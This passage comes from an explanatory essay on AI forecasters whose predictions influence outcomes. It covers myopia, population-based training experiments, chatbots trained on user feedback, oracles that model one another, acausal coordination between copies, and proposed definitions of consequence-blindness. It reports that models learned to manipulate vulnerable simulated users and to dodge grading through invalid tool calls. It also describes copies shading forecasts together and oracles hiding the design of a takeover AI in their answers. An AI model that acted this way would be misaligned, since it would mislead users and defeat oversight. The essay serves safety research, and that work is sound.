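If unresolved forecasts are scored by how likely they look to come true at the end of the hour, the predictor can raise its score as soon as readers react. A share-price forecast can move the market within minutes, and shortening the episode doesn't help, because the influence begins on publication. If only forecasts that resolve within the hour count, the predictor may have too little time for manipulation, though it would still benefit from nudging events toward any older forecast due to resolve in that hour. But it would have no reason to be accurate about next month's prices, or about most of what people want to know. Its users might be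 able to look further ahead by chaining many one-hour forecasts together.

Calling a period an episode also doesn't guarantee that training will limit a model's incentives to that period. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) separates the "intuitive episode", the unit a developer has in mind, from the "incentivized episode", the period over which training actually pushes a model to optimize for consequences. A developer might regard each word that a language model predicts as a separate episode, but the usual training also rewards the model for using its computation on one word in ways that help it predict later ones. Editing rewards after they are given can also lengthen the incentivized episode, because a model might learn to protect them from changes.

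### Which training methods look ahead

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning algorithms that are supposed to be short-sighted really are. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in the distribution of its own inputs. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by learning to predict its readers better, or by changing who its readers are and what they like until they become easy to predict.

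In the first of two very small tests, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction is always zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes less variable, and so easier to predict, in the next round. The false prediction adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and reduces the error later.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to the present round's reward but takes one point from the next round's. Always defecting therefore averages −0.5 points per round, compared with zero for always cooperating. The researchers set the agents to value only the present reward, so a properly myopic agent should defect.

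Ordinary training passed both tests. Carlsmith tentatively suggests this is because such methods reinforce the actions that did well within an episode, but not earlier behaviour that led to a favourable starting point.

The learners began to cooperate when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that cooperates in one round starts the next with an advantage, so it is more likely to survive selection. Large populations and frequent selection made the problem worse. A different outer loop, which rewarded the total over one or more rounds, also produced cooperation, but only when it covered more than one.

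An agent can also fail the second test without looking further ahead. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns, failed it in three of five runs without any outer loop. In those runs the agents cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. Because they usually cooperated, their previous move was usually cooperative too, so their estimates credited cooperation with a bonus that the previous move had earned. They therefore behaved as though they cared about the future, although nothing in their objective required it.

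The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment, so that a different learner benefits from each sacrifice. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommender. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. This extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones could not exploit the readers' reactions. Krueger and colleagues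 built these reactions into the simulation, so the experiment shows that a training method can exploit them but not how strong they are among real readers.

The tests are simple, but the outer loop is realistic. When a company releases several versions of a model, keeps the one with the best usage figures and builds the next from it, the company is also selecting on results that earlier answers helped to produce. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to keep deployment results out of both training and the selection of later predictors.

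### Systems that learn from their users

Since 2020, researchers have found stronger evidence that real systems change their own inputs. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among those who started with the chronological feed and shared their account details, 11.7% of the group that switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of the group that didn't switch. Turning the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect, because they kept the accounts they had followed. The accounts people follow help determine what they see next, so the algorithm had changed its own future inputs. The experiment doesn't show that X rewarded the algorithm for doing so.

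*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that did supply such a reward, but with simulated users. In one setting, a user asked a chatbot whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then decided whether to do it and kept rating the conversation. The researchers made users who went ahead have a good experience and give higher ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. In another setting, a chatbot whose booking tool had failed sometimes tried to talk the user out of the trip.

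The researchers acknowledge that the first setting is unrealistic, since few people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to smoke. But in a separate test with simulated therapy conversations, where only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the model learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. An average over all users could easily miss manipulation of such a small group.

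The clearest commercial example is Cursor's coding assistant Composer, which learns from the reactions of real users and is updated as often as every five hours. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the model had learned two ways to avoid being graded. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool commands, so the model learned to issue such commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing the reward.

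This resembles a predictor that minimises total error by discouraging questions. But Composer could gain from both tricks within a single task, so they aren't evidence that it was taking later tasks into account. Cursor also gives no figures for how often the broken commands occurred.

A system can change what people ask next even when its reward covers only the present reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Meta chatbot partly on the predicted chance that a user would respond to a message with a heart. In a live test, the most heavily trained version received 28% more hearts than the original. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so the model had learned to end conversations, sometimes when the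 user had only just said hello. This discouraged further questions from users, although the reward did not favour fewer questions.

Short-sighted rewards have other drawbacks. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that training on ratings from a single session favours replies that feel supportive at the time, even when they work against the user's longer-term interests. Developers might respond by rewarding long-term results, and Han and colleagues propose retention (whether users come back) as a future target. But a chatbot trained for retention would have a direct incentive to prompt more questions, much like the predictor that maximises total accuracy.

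Google DeepMind's MONA, which David Lindner discussed on the podcast AXRP (2025), is meant to keep the short horizon without ignoring the future. It trains a model to choose each action by whether a human thinks it is generally good, so any foresight has to come from the human.

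## How other AI systems that forecast the predictor restore its influence

The channels described so far all begin with someone reading the predictor's answer. A developer might try to block them by keeping the answer secret until the event is over. That could work if no other capable predictor existed, but another system may be able to work out the secret answer.

Suppose a research institute asks predictor A whether the bank will suffer a run, and shows nobody the answer. A newspaper runs predictor B, which uses A's design and track record to estimate that A would answer 90%. B relies on A's forecasts, so it also gives 90%, and the newspaper prints that figure. Depositors read it and withdraw their money, and the bank probably fails. If A were a system that would answer 10%, the newspaper would have printed 10% and the bank would probably have survived. A's answer therefore matters to A's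 accuracy even though nobody has read it.

A's design affects both its hidden answer and B's forecast of that answer, though the answer doesn't cause the forecast. A predictor that considers only what its answer causes would therefore ignore the connection. But a developer who keeps whichever version of A scores best could exploit it by accident. If B knows which version is in use, a version that reliably answers 90% helps cause the runs it forecasts, so it scores better than one that reliably answers 60%.

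### Two companies with one oracle each

Hudson and Treutlein describe a case in which neither system has to infer a hidden answer. OpenAI and DeepMind each build a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. OpenAI's oracle predicts as though nobody will see its own forecast, but takes into account that people will see DeepMind's. DeepMind's oracle does the same with the roles reversed, so each keeps adjusting to the other.

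Suppose two systems use the bank-run function from Oesterheld and colleagues, and each assumes that depositors will read only the other's latest forecast. If the first system forecasts 50%, the second calculates a 47.6% chance of a run and forecasts that. The first then forecasts 44.6%, and so on.

| Revisions | Starting at 50% | Starting at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 71.8% |
| 2 | 44.6% | 73.8% |
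| 3 | 41.0% | 75.9% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 80.3% |
| 10 | 11.6% | 88.0% |

Forecasts that start below 60% move toward 10%, the calm outcome, while those that start above 60% move toward 90%, where a run is probable. The difference between an opening forecast of 59% and one of 61% could therefore determine what happens to the bank. Whoever publishes first has a great deal of power over the outcome, perhaps without knowing it.

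Each system honestly answers the question its designers gave it, and neither chooses its forecast to improve its score, unlike the predictor that announced that a run was certain. Together they still produce a self-fulfilling forecast. Making each predictor blind to its own readers removes its incentive to steer the bank, but whether the bank survives still depends on what the predictors publish.

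Hudson and Treutlein expect the revisions to continue until they reach a fixed point or the systems run out of computing power. A predictor could also make these revisions internally, by modelling what the other system would answer, and stop after a few rounds. Hubinger and colleagues don't think this is necessarily dangerous, but they worry that nobody knows how a model would choose its initial guess. In the table, stopping after three rounds gives 41% or 76%, depending on that guess, and neither number would be accurate if depositors read it.

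Hudson and Treutlein also write that only fixed points can be an equilibrium for the two oracles. This is true for the bank, where gloomier forecasts make a run more likely, but not for Hudson's intensive care unit. There, no published forecast is accurate, because any forecast above 70% triggers extra care that cuts the risk of death from 90% to 20%. Two counterfactual oracles can still reach an equilibrium in which one forecasts 90% and the other 20%. Each is right about what would happen if the staff read only the other's forecast. The staff, who read both, would have no obvious way to choose between them.

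### More systems, or only one

A developer might instead design each oracle to predict a world in which it doesn't exist. Hudson and Treutlein argue that the revisions return if there are several such oracles. With three, each predicts a world with two, each of those predicts a world with one, and that one predicts a world with none, so every additional oracle adds a round of revision.

Suppose the chance of a run on a bank is 50% when nobody publishes a forecast, and that depositors react to several matching forecasts as they would to one. A lone oracle forecasts 50%. With two oracles from different companies, each forecasts 47.6%, and with eleven, each forecasts 11.6%, even though the bank's finances are the same in all three cases.

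Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, study this kind of feedback in groups of learning systems that retrain on data they have all influenced. They measure how far each system's best response can move when another system changes, then combine these numbers into one amplification factor for the whole network (the spectral radius of a matrix). If the factor is below one, disturbances die out and repeated retraining leads to a single stable point. If it is above one, there is no general guarantee of this, and they construct cases where losses keep mounting for a long time whatever learning method the systems use.

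In one of their examples, the systems form a ring and each affects only its neighbour. No system directly affects its own data, but the amplification factor still equals the strength of the links. The two companies form a ring of two. Near 60%, a one-point change in one company's forecast moves the other's by about 1.2 points, so the forecasts drift away from 60%. The same change moves the other's forecast by only about 0.4 points near 10% and 0.64 points near 90%, so the forecasts settle there.

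The factor also grows with the number of systems. If a one-point change in any system's forecast moves every other system's forecast by 0.2 points, the factor is 0.2 with two systems and reaches one with six. Mahrous and Di Pietro caution that a factor above one doesn't prove a network is unstable. They also note that the factor is hard to measure, because it depends on how systems would respond to changes that nobody has made.

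The forecasts may not settle. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study several predictors of the same outcome, such as hedge funds whose trades move the prices they forecast. In their equations, each prediction pushes the outcome away from itself, as a congestion warning does when drivers avoid the road. The predictors converge on accurate forecasts if they update in small enough steps. But for any fixed step size, enough combined influence, which can come from simply adding predictors, can make the system chaotic, so that tiny initial differences grow until the forecasts become unpredictable.

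A single oracle can have the same problem. Hudson and Treutlein imagine one that predicts a world in which it doesn't exist, and whose users ask it an important question. The question is strong evidence that people want an oracle's answer, so in the predicted world, where they have no oracle, they build one and ask it. This second oracle also predicts a world without itself, where people build a third, and so on. The answers pass back up the chain, and the first oracle may report a fixed point even though no other oracle actually exists.

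The simple stand-in that Hudson and Treutlein propose would fill the gap left by the missing oracle, but the real oracle's forecast would then depend on what the stand-in prints. In the bank example, the real oracle forecasts 47.6% if the stand-in always prints 50%, and 71.8% if it always prints 70%. Another option is to imagine that oracles exist but nobody can ever read their answers, so building a second one would be pointless.

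Other systems can also influence a predictor through its training. The usual plan for a counterfactual oracle is to hide its answer on a few randomly chosen occasions and train it only on those. In the discussion under Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), a commenter pointed out that several groups might do this without coordinating. If two companies each hide 1% of their answers independently, the other company's answer is visible in 99% of the cases from which each oracle learns. Each oracle then learns from a world that the other's forecasts have shaped. The companies could avoid this by using the same random draw to hide both answers at once, but every company with a widely read predictor would have to cooperate.

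### How well the systems must model one another

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that "there seems to be no clean way" for a model to ignore every situation of this kind. Telling a model to assume that nobody reads its output rules out only that model's own readers. Other models may still predict that output, and people may read what those models produce. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think developers would probably have to ask for predictions about a world with no powerful AI, which has its own difficulties.

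The severity of this problem depends partly on how closely B's forecast follows A's hidden answer. In the earlier example, where readers move an event's chance by 0.4 points per point of forecast, the best-scoring published forecast was 80%, which raised the true chance from 60% to 68%. Suppose instead that A's answer stays hidden and readers see only B's forecast. If B's forecast moves one point for every point that A's answer moves, A has as much influence as before. If it moves only a quarter of a point, A's best-scoring answer is 61.3%, which raises the true chance by about a tenth of a point, compared with 8 points when A's forecast was published.

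So a hidden predictor can gain little through this channel unless others can model it well or readers react very strongly. In the two-company case, however, both forecasts are public, so the loop can arise even if the systems model each other poorly. Each system needs only to read the other's forecast and roughly predict how depositors will respond. Developers could foresee this loop with today's technology, whereas influence through a hidden answer is mostly a concern about more capable systems.

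### How alike today's forecasters are

If five companies publish nearly the same forecast, hiding one of the forecasts changes almost nothing for readers, so an oracle that assumes nobody reads its answer is still predicting a world where people read forecasts like its own. Similarity also makes predictors easier to model, because one predictor doesn't need to understand another's inner workings if its own answer is a good guess at the other's.

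In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, but the correlation was still 0.78 after Spiro removed the 154 questions most suspected of this. Spiro concludes that the three models function as "a single oracle with noise".

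The 0.77 figure can't show how alike the models are, because they all face the same outcome, which pushes their errors in the same direction. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose two forecasters pick numbers at random, independently of each other, with a standard deviation of 20 points around 50%. If half the questions resolve yes, the shared outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of each forecaster's errors and the random picks contribute 0.04. Their errors would then have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or about 0.86.

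Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) ran a fairer test in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, holding the truth fixed by using only false claims. They recorded which claims each of 15 open-weight models accepted as true. The average error correlation was 0.25 for the models' written answers. When the researchers read the models' judgments from their internal activity instead, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The test used factual claims rather than forecasts, but the results suggest that the models do resemble each other, though much less than a correlation of 0.77 would imply.

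The resemblance may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of tests, where random choices would match 13% of the time, and 60% of the time on another collection. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that errors become more similar as capability rises.

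For the two-company case, the similarity of the forecasts matters more than the similarity of their errors. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 made forecasts very close to Gemini 3 Pro's, while those of Grok 4 and a model fine-tuned for forecasting differed more. When the researchers combined forecasts from the best mix of models, excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100, because other models could make up for the loss. Excluding Grok 4 lowered it by about 1.7 points. All five models used the same research process, which probably made them more alike than competing companies' systems would be. Even so, a reader who lost access to GPT-5's forecasts could have got much the same numbers from Gemini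 3 Pro.

Evidence on how well models predict one another is more mixed. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, showed models the exact test questions and asked how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure. The models' answers correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. They seem to have a general idea of how AI assistants behave but little special knowledge of themselves. When Claude Sonnet 4 was given another model's name and past results, its predictions correlated at 0.28 with that model's behaviour.

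A much simpler method, averaging the measured behaviour of the other models, worked better, with a correlation of 0.53. The correlation was 0.89 for exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, where models behave alike, but slightly negative on one test of whether AI agents follow company policy. A system trying to anticipate a hidden predictor might therefore do best by assuming that the predictor resembles other models, though it would be wrong whenever the predictor differs from them.

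Predicting how often a model gives in to pressure is different from predicting its forecast about a bank. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a closer design, in which a model learns that it must guess another model's choice and then chooses from a list of options. A direct test of this channel would replace the options with probabilities and check whether the guessing model's forecast moves when the other model changes.

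People would also have to act on the forecasts. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human crowd's forecasts moved toward the models', but mostly because both were moving toward the truth. After accounting for this, Spiro found no clear influence from the models. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Spiro also collected the models' forecasts in 2025, so Metaculus users could not have read them before making their own. These users are also unusually skilled forecasters, and are probably less inclined than a worried depositor to follow an AI's forecast.

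## Influence through copies and bargains without contact

The choices of two predictors can be linked even if neither reads or models the other. Suppose an engineer runs identical copies of a program in two rooms and gives both the same question. If one copy answers 7, so does the other. No signal passes between the rooms, so neither answer causes the other, but anyone who learns one answer knows both. Safety researchers call such a link acausal. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies of a model can give different answers. They still share tendencies, so a model's own leaning toward an answer gives it evidence about how its copies lean.

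How a program makes decisions determines whether the link changes what it does. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the option with the best effects, so each program takes the other's answer as given. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the option with the best expected outcome, counting the choice itself as evidence. Each program therefore expects that if it answers 7, the other will too, and it counts the results of both answers when it compares its options. Functional decision theory also has copies count both results, because an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its program everywhere that program runs.

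The box experiment with people was a small version of Newcomb's problem, the standard test case. The first box holds $1,000, and the second holds $1 million or nothing, depending on the prediction. Causal theory recommends taking both boxes. With these sums, evidential theory recommends taking only the second as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that 57 years of debate have not produced a consensus, and argues for the causal answer. A developer of safe predictors doesn't have to settle which theory is rational, and would prefer a causal reasoner even if it scored lower, because a predictor that gains by coordinating with its copies does so by influencing the world. In Hudson and Treutlein's terms, a causal oracle identifies itself with exactly one oracle and optimises only its predictions. They treat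 causal and acausal influence as the only possible channels, so an oracle that ignores both is consequence-blind.

### How ten copies undo myopia

Suppose ten copies of a forecasting model each advise a different ministry. Each copy is myopic, and any of them could bias its answer slightly in favour of existing plans. This would lower its own score by 0.02 points, but it would make the government a little more predictable and raise the score of each of the other nine copies by 0.01.

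A causal reasoner refuses, because shading lowers its own score by 0.02 and benefits only the others. A reasoner that treats the copies' choices as its own expects all ten to shade if it does. It would lose 0.02 by shading and gain 0.09 from the other nine, for a net gain of 0.07, so it accepts. It is still myopic, since it optimizes only its present score, yet all ten ministries now receive distorted advice.

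The copies don't have to be identical. If a predictor thinks that its own shading makes each of the other nine 30 percentage points more likely to shade, it expects to gain 0.027 from their shading and lose 0.02 from its own. Shading is worthwhile if the increase is more than about 22 points. This threshold depends on how much the copies can help one another. If each gained only 0.002 from another's shading, the nine contributions would add up to 0.018, which is less than the 0.02 lost, so even perfect copies would do better to answer honestly.

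The same reasoning applies across time, as with the button in *Open Problems with Myopia*. If the agent at every step presses it, each gains one point from its own press and loses ten from its predecessor's, but if none of them press it, each gets zero. So an agent that expects its predecessor to have chosen as it does will leave the button alone, even though it cares only about its own step.

For a predictor, the other agents may be its own past and future versions. In the bridge example, a small distortion in April's answer about a contractor helped January's forecast come true. A causal, myopic predictor has no reason to distort the April answer. An acausal one might do so anyway, because that would be evidence that the version running in June will do the same for April's forecast. Hudson and Treutlein think this is especially likely when a predictor expects more questions before the current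 one resolves, which is normal for long-range forecasts. They expect acausal models to be better at slow, subtle manipulation, and causal models to be more likely to make overt self-fulfilling prophecies at critical moments.

### Predictors that are unsure which copy they are

Causal reasoning offers less protection if a predictor can't determine which copy it is. In the earlier example, predictor A's answer stays hidden, but a newspaper's predictor B publishes an estimate of it. Suppose B makes this estimate by running an exact copy of A, and A can't determine whether it is the original or the copy. If it is the copy, its answer reaches readers through B, so it has ordinary causal influence on the event.

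In the earlier example, the accurate forecast was 60%, and each one-point change in the forecast led readers to move the true chance by 0.4 points. If A reasons causally and is certain it is the original, it answers 60%. If it thinks it is equally likely to be the original or the copy, it answers 65%, which raises the true chance to 62%. An evidential reasoner would answer 80% and raise the true chance to 68%, as it would if its own answer were going to be published.

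Hubinger and colleagues see a similar risk when people feed a model's output back into it as the next input. A model that is unsure of its place in the chain might choose early answers that make the later ones easier, even if it is optimizing only for the short run. They also discuss an attack in which a future AI runs many simulations of a predictor to influence the real one's predictions. If a thousand simulated copies get the same question as the real predictor, a predictor that assigns equal probability to being any of them puts the chance that it is the real one at 1 in 1,001. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want a predictor to assume that its data comes from particular physical sources, such as cameras or web pages, and not to search through every process that could have produced it. They doubt that training alone can guarantee this.

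Hubinger and colleagues point out that acausal reasoning can cause these problems even when a predictor is asked only about the past, which it can't causally affect. Suppose researchers ask a model how a bank would have fared in 2024 if interest rates had been higher. In that imagined year, depositors read forecasts from an earlier model that was trained in a similar way. The new model might infer that its answers closely resemble the earlier model's, and so treat its choice between 90% and 10% as evidence about which forecast those depositors read.

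The new model is then choosing among fixed points again, although it didn't exist in 2024. Its choice can't harm the depositors of that year. But the researchers, who wanted to know what would have happened, would instead get an answer selected for its score, and they might act on it today.

### Acausal trade between oracles

Copies can coordinate easily because they run the same program. In acausal trade, agents that may be quite different reach a deal by prediction alone. According to the LessWrong reference entry *Acausal Trade*, each agent benefits "by predicting what the other wants and doing it", perhaps without any direct evidence that the other exists. Each cooperates only because it predicts the other will cooperate on the same condition.

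*"Fully" acausal trade* (Armstrong, 2019) describes acausal trade as a deal between agents that cannot interact causally. Armstrong has argued that such deals could defeat both of the oracle designs he proposed with O'Rourke, the counterfactual oracle and the low-bandwidth oracle, whose answers are too short to contain a dangerous message.

The two companies from the earlier example show how the counterfactual design could fail. Each independently hides 1% of its oracle's answers and scores only those.

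| Answers that people read | Occasions in 10,000 | Oracles that earn a score |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 9,801 | Neither |
| Only A's | 99 | B |
| Only B's | 99 | A |
| Neither | 1 | Both |

Each oracle can hide in its answer the design of a powerful AI that, once built, will arrange events so that the other oracle's answer is exactly right. On 99 of the 100 occasions when A earns a score, people read B's answer, so A scores better if B has included the design. A's answer does the same for B on the 99 occasions when people read only A's answer. On the one occasion when both answers are hidden, including the design makes them slightly less accurate, but the oracles can keep the error small by putting the design in the last decimal places. On the other 9,801 occasions, people read both answers and the AI may take over the world. Neither oracle earns a score then, so neither has a reason to prevent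 the takeover, although this indifference to what happens when people read its answer was supposed to make a counterfactual oracle safe.

Low-bandwidth oracles could do something similar by each contributing a small piece of the design. Building only one oracle wouldn't solve the problem if it wasn't sure it was the only one, because it could design an AI that searches for other oracles and rewards those that would have done the same.

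This worst case requires an oracle able to design such an AI and people careless enough to build it before the forecasts resolve. Armstrong thought its probability would not be too high at first, and noted that it depends on the number of significant figures in an answer. Rounding would help, because a single forecast rounded to a whole percentage point carries less than seven bits of information, but it would not help against many oracles that combine their answers.

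### Armstrong's defence

Making one oracle reason causally may not prevent this deal if the other oracle does not. Two causal oracles would not strike it, but a developer controls only one of them. Suppose A is causal, B is not, and each knows the other's code. B commits to including the design. A can then work out that, whenever its own answer is hidden and people read B's, the resulting AI will make the message containing the design that benefits B the correct one. A gives that message because it expects the message to be correct.

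A is accurately predicting a world that B has corrupted, not bargaining, and a consequence-blind predictor would give the same answer. Blindness removes a predictor's own incentive to steer events, but it doesn't stop another system from using the predictor to steer them. A commenter on Armstrong's argument described a case with no bargaining on either side, in which one oracle forecasts share prices and another forecasts crop yields. If both forecasts encoded the same hostile AI, and that AI would then manipulate markets and harvests to match them, both forecasts would be correct.

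Armstrong proposes a defence called AFDT ("anti-FDT", where FDT is functional decision theory). An oracle using this decision rule starts with a fixed default answer, such as a blank message. It assumes that every copy or simulation of itself gives this default, and works out how the rest of the world, including other oracles, would respond. It then chooses its real answer as if that choice had no connection with anything it has worked out. Another oracle gains nothing by offering it a deal, because the AFDT oracle behaves as if it will always send a blank message, so both oracles answer honestly.

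The rule makes the oracle less accurate, because it predicts how others would respond to the default rather than to what it actually says. Hudson and Treutlein's simple stand-in has the same drawback. Armstrong also points out that the other oracle could pretend it will include the design no matter what. An AFDT oracle that believed this would go along with it, so it has to recognise that the threat exists only to influence it. If someone built the other oracle to behave this way, the AFDT oracle has to recognise the builder's plan as well.

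The rule also doesn't help if low-bandwidth oracles answer one after another, because each can see the previous piece of the design and add the next using only ordinary causal reasoning. An AFDT agent also does badly in situations where cooperating with copies is beneficial, so it would have an incentive to replace itself with a successor that uses a different rule. A developer would have to make sure that training didn't remove the rule.

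AFDT also requires the oracle to know which copy it is. Armstrong suggests telling it that it is the oracle in this box, answering this question, and that it should act as if this were true even if it isn't. A commenter objected that a distant superintelligence could include the same instruction in its simulations. It is also hard to see what would make a predictor trained only on examples treat one particular box as special.

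### Whether trained predictors reason this way

All of these arguments assume that a predictor weighs its options according to some decision theory. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure that decision theory is the right concept to describe how a predictor relates to its predictions. A network that has simply learned to report probabilities might never compare shading its predictions with reporting them honestly, in which case the ten-copy deal wouldn't really be an option for it.

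The deals also differ in how much the parties need to know about each other. Armstrong's oracles know each other's code, whereas Blandfort and Pawar found that current language models predict each other's behaviour poorly. Bargains between unrelated systems therefore seem unlikely for now, but copies of one model need only know that they are copies, and companies already run many copies at once. A predictor that wrongly thought others were similar enough to follow its example could also do harm, because it might still distort its own answer.

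Today's models understand the theory well. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and others published a dataset of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, now known as DTBench. According to Epoch AI, 407 of its questions have objectively correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and another 130 are about what the model itself would do. Random guessing scores 40% on the 407 questions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly.

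The original study found that models which understood the theories better were more likely to favor evidential theory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern in recent Claude models, and adds that agreement with evidential theory rises when a model uses more computation to answer. The models may be following functional theory instead. In 102 transcripts, Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what functional theory or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that functional and evidential theory recommended the same answer, which it always chose. In the other 12, it concluded that their recommendations differed, and it chose functional theory's ten times.

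This distinction doesn't matter for the ten copies, since shading is the better choice under both theories. It is also unclear how far the answers reflect what a model would do in practice. In one transcript that Anthropic published, Mythos 5 names the paper the puzzle comes from and works out which answer is expected.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested choices more directly by having nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The researchers then told the models how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times.

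Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and never at 100%. In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified cooperation as the best way to increase their own payoff, and rarely mentioned the other player's welfare. This reasoning undoes myopia, because a model can cooperate with its copies without caring about them.

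Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to similarity scores even when the researchers said the scores came from coin tosses or dice. When models judged similarity by reading another model's answers and reasoning, they tended to rate the other model as very similar, even on difficult exam questions where the two had often answered differently. But cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players, which is some reassurance about ten copies. The researchers also stated the payoffs and asked for a choice, while a forecaster only has to supply a number and may never consider what its copies are doing.

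Training could push models in either direction. Anthropic cites an argument that reinforcement learning favours causal reasoning, because many of its methods reinforce the actions that earned more reward. Suppose a developer trains the ten copies together and reinforces those that score above average. If four of them shade, each of the four gains 0.03 from the others and loses 0.02, a net gain of 0.01, while each honest copy gains 0.04. The honest copies come out 0.03 ahead however many others shade, so such training would tend to eliminate shading. Choosing between whole models has the opposite effect. If a developer releases one version whose copies all shade and another whose copies are all honest, the shading version scores 0.07 higher on average, and a developer who chooses by score will keep it.

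## Attempts to define the goal and where they fall short

To train or test a predictor to ignore all four channels, a developer needs a precise definition of "ignore". Researchers have proposed several definitions that lead to much the same mathematics. Each leaves something for the developer to specify, and the forecast can depend heavily on that choice.

### The 2023 wording

Hudson and Treutlein define a blind oracle as one that disregards every connection between its prediction and its world model, which is its internal picture of how things are and how they work. Read literally, this would rule out forecasting, since a good forecast has to depend on the predictor's beliefs about the world. The sensible reading is that the predictor's beliefs may determine its forecast, but its choice of forecast may not change those beliefs.

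In the earlier notation, a consequence-aware predictor chooses the forecast p that maximizes S(p, f(p)), so changing p also changes the probability of the event. A blind predictor first settles on a probability q, then chooses p to maximize S(p, q) with q fixed. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the best forecast is always p = q. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss the same separation as a way to get honest forecasts without giving the forecaster a reason to prefer one fixed point to another.

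This covers all four channels without naming any of them. The predictor treats the depositors' reactions, a rival system's guess, the answers of copies and the ministry's next question as settled parts of the world, so none of them gives it anything to gain by distorting p.

But the definition doesn't specify where q comes from. Suppose the predictor's model of the world includes a machine in the newspaper's basement that prints a forecast every morning, which depositors read, but doesn't identify that machine as the predictor itself. To estimate q, the predictor has to simulate the machine, which is itself simulating a machine, and so on. Like the exchange between the two companies' oracles, this chain ends near 10% or 90%, depending on the first guess, and the predictor prints a forecast that then comes true.

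This predictor never chose a number because of the effects it would have, so it satisfies the definition. But the newspaper still printed a self-fulfilling forecast, and an arbitrary starting guess determined whether the bank was likely to survive.

Every blind predictor faces some version of this problem. To forecast what will happen to a real bank, it must assume what number depositors will read. If it assumes the number it will print, its forecast is a fixed point. If it assumes any other number, it forecasts a world slightly different from the real one.

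A predictor that answers questions about imaginary worlds might be blind to its effects in the real world but not in the imagined one, or the reverse. Hudson and Treutlein describe an oracle that is unaware of any effect on the real world but chooses its answers to manipulate the imagined one, through links with similar systems there. A full definition would have to require blindness in both worlds.

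### Lonely causal decision theory

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Shimi and Hubinger, 2021) proposes a rule of choice that an agent could follow step by step:

1. The agent builds a causal model, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, in which some points are marked as the decisions of agents.
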